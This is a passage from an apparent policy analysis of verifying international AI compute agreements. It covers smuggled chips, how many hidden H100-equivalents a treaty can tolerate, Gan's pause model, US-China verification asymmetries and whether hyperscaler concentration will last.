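It would be a mistake to add 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the world total of 20.2 million. You, Somala and Edelman, in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, count chips when their makers ship them, so a chip that Nvidia sold to a cloud company in Singapore is already in the total. If a smuggler later took it to Shanghai, it probably still sits in the "Others" category of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The correct adjustment moves it from "Others" to China and leaves the total alone:

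| Smuggled H100-equivalents | In China | Others | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the published split) | 1.12 million | 3.36 million | 20.2 million |
| 290,000 | 1.41 million | 3.07 million | 20.2 million |
| 660,000 | 1.78 million | 2.70 million | 20.2 million |
| 1.6 million | 2.72 million | 1.76 million | 20.2 million |

At the median, China's share of the world total rises from just over 5% to about 9%, before counting the smaller Chinese chipmakers.

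Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain without an identified owner, and they use that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The million probably already includes many smuggled chips, so adding it to an estimate of smuggled chips would count those chips twice.

But the limit is less reliable than it looks, because a chip can have a known buyer and still be missing. On paper, Megaspeed owns 136,000 chips, but Nvidia could not find 50,000 of them. A researcher who traced all 136,000 to Megaspeed would subtract the missing ones from the untraced remainder too.

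The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips, since the buyers broke American law rather than Chinese law. It could declare them under an agreement, and would have a reason to if inspectors were likely to find them anyway. The owners might hesitate to come forward while the United States could still punish them or their suppliers. An amnesty for past purchases would reward some smugglers, but it would probably add more chips to the register than further investigations would.

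## How much unseen compute an agreement can tolerate

If inspectors traced 95% of the world's AI chips to known owners, about a million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would remain untraced. That is also Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Whether the fifth premise holds depends on what a cheater could do with that many chips, and how soon.

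### From hidden chips to training time

Suppose that each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 useful operations per second, about half of an H100's peak speed at 8-bit precision. The Grok 4 training run took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so a million chips could repeat it in

5 × 10^26 / (10^6 × 10^15) = 500,000 seconds, or about 6 days

The same run would take 58 days on 100,000 chips and 19 months on 10,000. These times assume a single working cluster, steady operation and competent staff. A secret project would probably fall short on all three.

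The first assumption is the least realistic for a million chips. Most untraced chips belong to scattered owners with no connection to any secret project. A state that gathered a million H100s in one place would need about 1.3 gigawatts to run them, based on Scher and Thiergart's figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000. A large nuclear power station produces that much, and the cooling equipment would be visible from space. Hiding 100,000 chips is more plausible. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might power a cluster of that size without using the public grid.

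The cheater would also need somewhere to put the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). Dividing the chips among existing buildings would avoid this delay, but Scher and Thiergart's example assumes that a state training across 20 sites would need 30% more computing.

Steady use is hard to achieve too. If the chips averaged a quarter of their peak speed instead of half, the run would take twice as long. Inexperienced staff would waste time on failed attempts, and even good staff need to run experiments first. If this preparation used as much computing as the final run, the time would double again. Together, these three handicaps would lengthen the project by a factor of 1.3 × 2 × 2 = 5.2:

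| H100-equivalents | Ideal conditions | With all three handicaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 6 days | 1 month |
| 100,000 | 58 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 19 months | 8 years |

The handicaps are guesses, but they show how much depends on the cheater's skill. A state with 100,000 hidden chips might need two months or ten, and inspectors who took six months to find the chips would be in time only if it needed ten.

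A cheater could also save time by starting from a finished model and training it further. For this reason, the MIRI treaty draft sets a lower cap of 10^23 operations on further training of existing models. Even 16 H100s, which the draft would leave unmonitored, could reach that cap in about ten weeks.

### How the answer depends on the rule

Repeating the Grok 4 run is only one possible violation. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would make training illegal above a set amount of compute. The MIRI draft sets the lowest limit, at 10^24 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes 10^25, and both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* propose 10^27, about twice the size of the Grok 4 run.

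An agreement can tolerate a hidden cluster if the other parties would find it and respond before it finished a forbidden run. The largest such cluster, in H100-equivalents working under ideal conditions, is roughly:

| Limit on training (operations) | If detection and response take 6 months | If they take 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 63 | 32 |
| 10^25 | 630 | 320 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
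| 10^27 | 63,000 | 32,000 |

An agreement with a limit of 10^27 can therefore tolerate a thousand times as many hidden chips as one with a limit of 10^24. The higher limit also suits the available methods of detection, since a site with 32,000 H100-equivalents is usually visible if nobody is disguising it. Nobody could find 32 chips by looking at buildings, so an agreement with the lower limit would have to rely on tracking chips and on informers, and its parties could never be sure they had caught everyone.

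The fifth premise is therefore reasonable for a cap near today's largest training runs, unless a state is very good at concealment. It is false for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, if that limit is taken literally, because a thousand hidden chips, or 0.005% of the world total, could exceed it in 12 days.

A state could break the rule without building anything dangerous, however. A run of 10^24 operations is 500 times smaller than the Grok 4 run, so a state that secretly completed one with current methods would still be far behind existing models. The low limit provides a safety margin, and security depends on how long that margin lasts. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10^24 operations would match the Grok 4 run in a little under six years. With 12 months to detect and respond, the tolerable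 hidden cluster would shrink at the same rate, from 16,000 H100-equivalents in the first year to about 600 after three years.

The MIRI draft would try to slow this decline by restricting research as well as training. A cap on compute alone would not stop the decline because, as Finke observes, better data and algorithms would keep improving the models developers could train under the cap.

In *Part III* of a series on security devices for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) are less worried about falling compute requirements. They argue that better algorithms usually also help developers with large clusters, so those developers stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defenses. An agreement would then need to control only the most advanced AI at any given time. This is a good argument for a cap that rises over time, but a weaker one for a complete pause, because law-abiding developers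 would have stopped advancing and a hidden project would not.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest a practical standard for a chip census. They doubt that verifiers could prove no secret government data center exists, but think verifiers could reduce the computing power of unexplained chips to roughly what is available from other minor sources, such as gaming hardware. Finding a few more data center chips after that would add little security, since a cheater could buy gaming chips instead.

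### Why a fixed percentage becomes less safe

The world's stock of AI chips is growing quickly, so a constant untraced share means more untraced chips every year. At the end of 2025, 1% of the world total was about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in 29 days. If the total reached 200 million, as the Plan A scenario assumes for the start of 2029, 1% would be 2 million, and the run would take three days. To keep the untraced amount below 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have had to trace 99.5% of the total in 2025 and would have to trace 99.95% in 2029.

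Tracking every new chip from the factory would stop the untraced amount from growing, but failing to track even a very small share would undo this. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) notes that under Plan A the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, while software progress was paused. Starting from 200 million H100-equivalents, that growth would add nearly 20 billion. If one in a thousand of these went untracked, the untraced amount would grow by about 20 million, as many as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

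Plan A's supporters see this growth as a benefit, because a hidden project would fall further behind the legal ones. Astral Codex Ten reports their estimate that a project using the hidden 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate is compatible with the much shorter times given here. The same 3 million H100-equivalents could repeat the Grok 4 training run in two days, but Grok 4 is an existing model and would give nobody a decisive advantage.

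Forethought objects that if the deal collapsed, both countries could turn all this extra legal compute to unrestricted AI development at once, and progress would be much faster than if they had never paused. Growth in legal compute therefore makes hidden chips less important but open withdrawal more dangerous, and counting chips cannot prevent a country from withdrawing.

### Gan's model of a pause

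Gan's model adds governments' incentives to keep or break an agreement, which training times do not show. In the model, a leading country and a follower agree to pause AI development for 36 months, and each can secretly break the agreement. The follower's catch-up time starts at 12 months and shrinks as both countries keep installing chips.

Each outcome has a value for each country. In Gan's main example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other finds out too late. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own program and both are back in the race, at 1.0. A cheater therefore gambles on getting 3.2 and risks ending up with 1.0. The gamble stops being attractive when inspectors have at least a 32% chance of catching it in time:

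0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5

Inspectors with less time have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%. If they would uncover a violation at an average rate of *m* per month, and have *w* months before it succeeds, their chance of success is

1 − e^(−m × w)

This reaches 32% when *m* × *w* is 0.383. As *w* shrinks during the pause, *m* has to rise, and monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Neither would accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between keeping the pause (2.5) and racing (1.0). The highest rate they would accept is therefore 1.5 / 27 = 0.056, or about one finding every 18 months. At that rate inspectors need 6.9 months, and from month 18.9 of the pause the follower could catch up in less time. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but only at a rate neither country would accept.

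The cost of monitoring has a large effect on this date. The rows for savings of 10% and 25% interpolate between Gan's published results:

| Cost of monitoring | Time inspectors need | Pause is supportable until |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 13.8 months | It cannot start |
| Main example | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| 10% lower | 6.2 months | About month 22 |
| 25% lower | 5.2 months | About month 27 |
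| Half | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |

In the last row, monitoring is still affordable at month 31.8. The model stops there because only about four months of the pause remain, too little time for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts anyway.

A slow response has the opposite effect. If the leader needed two months to restart its program after a finding, the pause in the main example would be supportable only until month 10.9.

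### What Gan assumes

Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates should not be read as forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The 27 is not a sum of money or a number of inspectors. The six-month gap between the countries has more support, because Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months, but Epoch AI's sales figures imply that it doubles about every nine, which would give inspectors more time.

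These results depend heavily on some of the assumptions. Gan fixes the time available to catch a cheating *leader* at 12 months. If that time also shrank as computing power grew, the pause might be supportable only until month 12.4. Gan's main example also uses lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario behind the model, in which an immediate race would end in catastrophe 80% of the time. Under that scenario's higher risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond would not be believable. Safety research during the pause would gradually make a race less dangerous, and the agreement would be supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

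The 32% is also a low standard. It is enough to make cheating not worthwhile for a government with these values, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. If the parties insisted that cheating succeed no more than 10% of the time, the required monitoring would cost each country 5.2 even on the first day, more than three times what it gains from the pause. They would accept this standard only if monitoring cost less than 30% of Gan's figure.

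Aarne and Petrie use a simpler model to ask when a country would keep an agreement. They set the value of keeping it at 1 and the value of losing a race at 0. Cheating does not pay if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × cheater's chance of winning < 1

In this model, if winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, a government would cheat only if it had at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough. Hidden chips matter because they raise the cheater's chance of winning. The number of hidden chips an agreement can tolerate therefore depends partly on how much each government values winning, which inspectors cannot measure.

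### What cheaper monitoring would be worth

Concentration should make monitoring cheaper, since inspectors can cover more chips per visit and deal with fewer companies. In Gan's main example, each 10% saved keeps the pause supportable for roughly three more months at first. But concentration can lower only part of the cost. If the budget were split evenly between checking declared chips and searching for hidden ones, and concentration halved only the cost of checking, the total would fall by 25%. The pause would then be supportable until about month 27, compared with month 31.8 if the whole budget were halved.

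Even that may overstate the benefit, because the savings could come in the wrong country. For most of the pause, the follower's shrinking catch-up time determines how much monitoring the agreement needs. If the United States is the leader and China the follower, the hardest task is detecting a secret Chinese project. The five hyperscalers are American, and cheaper inspections in the United States would not help with that task. A similarly short list of owners in China would help more, if one exists.

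The equipment may not be very expensive. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, put the initial cost of verification hardware at several billion dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. This estimate can't be converted into Gan's units, but both countries could clearly afford it. The loss of secrecy, which Gan leaves out, may matter more. A government might be willing to pay for the cameras but still refuse to let a rival's inspectors see what they record.

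### When one side is easier to see

An AI treaty could give China much more assurance about American compute than it gives the United States about Chinese compute. Most chips in the United States belong to companies that publish accounts, buy from foreign suppliers and build data centers that outsiders can find. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI compute, according to IFP, an American think tank. China has fewer chips, but they are harder to trace. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of the country's computing power, and their owners have reason to hide them. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers, at least 88 of which had documented ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under American sanctions. Strider sells intelligence about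 such ties, and not all 856 organizations own chips. Still, an inspector would have many more organizations to ask about in China than in the United States.

American negotiators would probably complain that they were revealing more about American compute than they were allowed to learn about China's. They could add that no foreign supplier can confirm Huawei's production. Chinese officials may know far more about China's chips than foreigners do, which would worsen the imbalance because they could choose what to reveal.

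China would also have complaints. The United States has so many chips that even a small error in its count could conceal a very large cluster, and Beijing might distrust the records of American companies and their foreign suppliers. If China declared its smuggled chips, it would help Washington find and close the routes they came through. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as one half of a strategy to push China back as far as possible while the United States widens its lead in computing power. Chinese officials who read that would have little reason to tell the same government where their data centers are. They might also say that America's hidden chips are a minor worry, because its declared ones would be enough to win a race if it left the agreement.

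Both sides have a point, and whose compute looks harder to verify depends on whether the uncertainty is measured as a percentage or in chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, but if the errors in its separate estimates are independent, the true figure could be as high as 2.7 million. If China declared 1.8 million, the United States would be unable to rule out another 900,000, or 50% more. If China knew the hyperscalers' purchases to within 5%, it would be unable to rule out about 700,000 undeclared H100-equivalents on the American side. The uncertainty about China's compute would be ten times larger as a percentage, but similar in number of chips.

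A treaty that required each country to account for 95% of its chips would favor the United States, because the seven largest American owners could leave 785,000 H100-equivalents unexplained, while China could leave only 90,000. A fixed allowance, such as 50,000 each, would be fairer, as it would be for a military exemption. The American count would then have to be accurate to 0.3% and the Chinese count to 2.8%, so the United States, which has better records, would face the stricter standard. Neither country could meet its standard today.

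More intrusive inspections could narrow the gap, but they would reveal more about China than about the United States, because less is publicly known about China's sites. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense policy publication, argues that each additional check can reveal something of military value, and each attempt to protect that information leaves some doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite that doubt to demand further checks. For example, an American senator could cite the 900,000 unseen chips that China might have, even if none of them existed.

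## Whether the concentration will last, and what relying on it would cost

The sixth premise is that AI compute will stay this concentrated for as long as an agreement lasts. The five hyperscalers' combined share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, but two years is a short record for an agreement that might run for decades. Epoch AI begins the series in 2024 because it has tracked Google's TPUs only since 2023. The series ends just before 2026, when Anthropic planned to start buying large numbers of chips for itself.

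### How quickly the share could change

The stock of AI chips is growing so fast that the share depends mainly on who buys the next ones. If the stock grows by a factor *g* in a year, and the five companies buy a fraction *s* of the new computing power, their share at the end of the year is

(71% + s × (g − 1)) / g

These results assume that the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of sales:

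| Share of new compute the five buy | Their share of the stock, end of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 79% |
| 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 60% | 64% | 62% |
| 50% | 58% | 53% |
| 40% | 52% | 45% |

To lose their majority by the end of 2027, the five companies would have to buy less than about 46% of the compute added by then. Their share rose to 71% over the past two years, so they must have bought more than 71% of the compute added in that period.

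Even if the five companies' share of compute stayed constant, inspectors would have many more chips to find outside them. Other owners held about 5.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If total compute grew 2.5-fold a year for two more years, they would hold about 37 million, or 59 million if the five companies' share fell to 53%.

### What could raise the share

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the year and more in 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine American and Chinese companies, including all five hyperscalers, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. Only part of this money buys chips. Google said that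 servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, and data centers the rest.

The companies are running short of spare cash to pay for this growth. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. The companies can still borrow more cheaply than their challengers. According to Tom's Hardware, when OpenAI looked into financing its own data centers, lenders reportedly offered much better terms if Oracle signed the lease instead.

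Power contracts also favor companies that planned early. Google has $924 billion in future purchase commitments, part of a set of long-term agreements covering equipment, leases and energy. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* cites a BloombergNEF forecast that the United States will be 19 gigawatts short of electrical capacity by 2035, even if data centers burn gas on site. A well-funded newcomer might still have to wait years for a grid connection.

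In-house chips have helped Google and Amazon grow without relying entirely on Nvidia. But Google now sells TPU systems to other companies, and Fitzgerald quotes Google as saying that building inventory for those sales reduced its cash flow. Each TPU that Google sells raises the buyer's share of AI compute. Epoch AI (2026) credits every TPU to Google but plans to reconsider this.

### What could lower it

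The AI developers that rent from the hyperscalers have begun to arrange their own supply. In July 2026, Anthropic agreed to a deal for up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reports that the first gigawatt will start arriving in the first half of 2027. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes the deal as a purchase, but AMD's headline uses the word "deploy", so it is unclear who will own the chips.

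OpenAI plans a 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia for 2028 and will lead its design and financing. It has also signed a 20-year lease in southern Ohio, where the first phase covers 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) called the Ohio project OpenAI's first step toward controlling its own infrastructure, but OpenAI will be a tenant there. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate the campus. Nvidia will supply the chips and guarantee up to $105 billion of the buildings' value.

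Some of the other changes that people cite as a loosening of the hyperscalers' hold affect only who uses the chips:

| Development | Latest figure | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic orders TPUs from Broadcom | $21 billion | Ownership |
| Anthropic deploys AMD chips | Up to 2 gigawatts | Probably ownership |
| OpenAI builds in Georgia and leases in Ohio | 7.45 gigawatts | Control of the sites, perhaps ownership of the chips |
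| Neoclouds expand | CoreWeave had 4% of world compute at the end of 2025 | Ownership, even if a hyperscaler rents the chips |
| SpaceX rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic | About 300,000 H100-equivalents | Use only |
| Governments support local projects | 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 | Ownership, mostly by companies |
| China makes more of its own chips | 0.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | Ownership |

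IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) puts the Colossus deal at roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. But SpaceX still owns the chips, so the deal does not change the five companies' share. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google, so Google uses some chips it does not own.

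The planned purchases would probably reduce the concentration but not end it. The AMD deal and OpenAI's two sites add up to 9.45 gigawatts. At the density Google expects in Omaha in 2028, that capacity would hold about 22 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of the 200 million the Plan A scenario assumes for the start of 2029. If the developers owned all of these chips, and the five companies would otherwise have bought them, the five companies' share would be about 60% instead of 71%.

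The hyperscalers' share could fall by more if the leading developers keep outgrowing the rest of the industry. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and their use quadruples every year while the world total triples. They would use 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If they owned half of what they used at the 40% stage, and the hyperscalers held 71% of all the compute the two developers didn't own, the hyperscalers' share would be 57%.

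A ten-point fall in the five companies' share of AI compute could be a minor inconvenience or a serious loss of information, depending on who the new owners are. Anthropic (2026) expects to put the vast majority of the capacity from its latest agreement with Google and Broadcom in the United States. The American government could ask Anthropic for a list of those chips as easily as it could ask Google, but it would have much less influence over chips that Huawei made and sold in China.

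### Conflicts of interest

Google sells computing to Anthropic, competes with it and profits from its success. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, says the parent companies of the three largest clouds supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the same firms. If a treaty made Google report on its customers' AI training, Google would have reason to exaggerate a rival's violations and overlook its own. It might also learn more about its rivals' plans. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* summarizes a January 2025 study by US Federal Trade Commission staff, who found that partnerships with AI developers already give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others cannot get.

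New financial ties also weaken the checks that depend on buyers and sellers having opposing interests. AMD will be both an investor in Anthropic and its supplier. Nvidia is taking a stake in SB Energy, and The Information reports that Google guarantees the debt and leases of some companies that host TPUs. AMD could lose money if inspectors caught Anthropic hiding chips, so matching records from the two companies would be weaker evidence than matching records from companies with no financial ties.

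These conflicts are manageable when inspectors are counting chips. An inspector who checks serial numbers in a Google data center does not need to know whose work is running, and can check the chips Google uses itself in the same way as those it rents out. Penalties for false declarations would give the companies a reason to report accurately. The six kinds of check that Baker and colleagues propose rely on chips, monitoring devices, staff and intelligence agencies, so none requires inspectors to take a cloud company's word.

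The conflicts are harder to manage when inspectors want to know what the chips are doing, because most of the devices for checking this independently are not ready. One solution is structural separation, a competition policy recommended by Ramzanali, which means splitting a company's cloud business from businesses that conflict with it. If Google DeepMind and Google's cloud business were separate companies, inspectors would have an outside customer's records, which they now lack.

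Suppliers can collude too. Between 1998 and 2002, memory makers including Samsung and Hynix fixed prices for DRAM, a common type of computer memory. Inspectors who used memory deliveries to check a count of AI chips would rely on the same two companies. According to the OECD's account of the cartel, the European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million but gave immunity to another member, Micron, for reporting it. An agreement could offer similar immunity to the first company that revealed a false declaration.

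### Competition policy

Competition authorities in several countries have studied the cloud market because so few companies control it. Ramzanali writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have two thirds of the market, while the three largest American banks have 35% of theirs. A verification system could make this concentration harder to reduce, because a government that relied on five companies to count chips might hesitate to break them up. The companies' lawyers could also argue that a breakup would endanger the treaty.

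The cost of inspections could also lead smaller owners to give up their own chips and rent from a cloud company such as Amazon. Suppose, for illustration, that inspections cost each site $1 million a year, whatever its size. A site with 1,000 H100s, which would have cost $34 million at the launch price, would pay about 3% of the value of its chips each year, while a site with 100,000 would pay about 0.03%. Any fixed cost would put a similarly larger burden on small sites.

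Much of this depends on how the drafters write the rules. They can require every owner or operator above a certain size to report, so that a startup with 2,000 chips and Google are covered on the same terms. Governments could fund inspections by charging the same fee per H100-equivalent, so that large sites paid most of the cost. Owners below the threshold would have no reporting costs, though a higher threshold would leave more chips uncounted.

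Competition remedies need not disrupt a count of AI chips, because they usually change who owns a business without moving its machines. If a court ordered Amazon to sell its cloud division, the chips would stay in the same buildings, and the register would need the new owner's name. Ramzanali's proposed law combines structural separation with know-your-customer rules, which suggests that one government could pursue competition and oversight at once.

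Ramzanali also proposes making it easier for customers to move data and work between clouds, which would help smaller providers compete. But it would also help a customer divide a forbidden training run among several providers, none of which would see the whole. Detecting this would require combining the providers' records. The companies should not do this themselves, since the OECD warns that cooperation between competitors can lead to collusion. A government office or an international inspectorate could combine the records and keep them confidential.

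### Concentrated power and single points of failure

At the end of 2025, Google owned a quarter of the world's AI compute. If it refused to report, or if hackers altered its records, a count that relied on the companies would have a gap of 5 million H100-equivalents. If one small cloud company refused, it would hardly matter. Ramzanali points out that dependence on a few clouds already causes trouble outside AI, where outages have grounded flights and halted government services.

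Abuse of power is a more serious danger. Officials who could see how everyone used AI chips, and could have a few executives cut off any customer, might use that power against political opponents or to favor a friendly company. The executives would gain influence too, because the government would need their cooperation to meet its treaty obligations. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could centralize information and power.

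The hyperscalers already have this much computing power, and abandoning verification would not reduce it. But a treaty could give governments a new reason to protect the companies' position, and it would create a central register that does not exist today. The best safeguard is to collect only the information needed for a count. If an agreement also needs a way to shut chips down, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve each shutdown. They would also limit oversight to projects that use thousands of chips. Inspectors can reduce the risk from a single corrupted record by keeping their own copies and comparing them with suppliers' records.

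### Using the concentration without requiring it

Inspectors could start with the five hyperscalers because they hold most of the chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the largest chip owners by 2029, inspectors would add them. This approach uses the concentration while it lasts without giving anyone a reason to preserve it.

A treaty that named the five companies, or allowed only licensed cloud providers to own large clusters, would protect those companies from new competitors. The count would also become less accurate whenever one of them sold chips to a company that the treaty did not cover. The withdrawn AI Diffusion rule partly took this approach for foreign purchases.

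Rules that mention no company can still favor large cloud companies. Under the MIRI draft, the owner of a small cluster would keep its chips but have to move them to a monitored facility. The nearest suitable one might belong to Microsoft, which could charge high rents or offer to buy the chips. To bring chips into fewer buildings without leaving them in the hands of fewer companies, an agreement could require monitored facilities to accept other owners' chips on equal terms, or governments could pay for independent facilities.

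### Rules that follow the chips

A treaty based on named companies could miss projects like Anthropic's data centers with Fluidstack, a British cloud company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described the project as the first major construction Anthropic had undertaken directly instead of through its cloud partners. According to Lockwood, other companies develop the land and buildings, Fluidstack appears to install and run the chips, Anthropic uses them, and Google has agreed to step in if Fluidstack cannot pay its leases. Although the chips are Google's TPUs, none of the five hyperscalers seems to own or operate them, so a treaty that required reports only from those five might not cover them.

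If operators had to report any site above a threshold, Fluidstack would have to declare these chips. A threshold based on sites is also harder to avoid than one based on owners. A company with 10,000 chips in one building could divide them on paper among 20 subsidiaries with 500 each, but the building would still contain 10,000 chips.

Each chip would also need a record that carried over when it changed owners. Epoch AI notes that AI clusters can serve as collateral for loans, and Converge Digest lists private lenders among the backers of Anthropic's computing. If a cloud company went bankrupt, its lenders could seize 50,000 chips and sell them to dozens of buyers within weeks. An agreement could hold the seller responsible for each chip until the buyer registered it, and require lenders to take on the same duty before accepting chips as collateral. Inspectors would then have someone to ask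 about every chip, even after its original owner had closed.

These rules would keep the count complete if the hyperscalers' share fell, but the count would become more expensive because inspectors would have to deal with more owners, more reports and probably more sites. An agreement could prepare for this by tying the inspectors' budget to the number of registered sites and chips, so governments would not have to negotiate a new budget every time the market changed.
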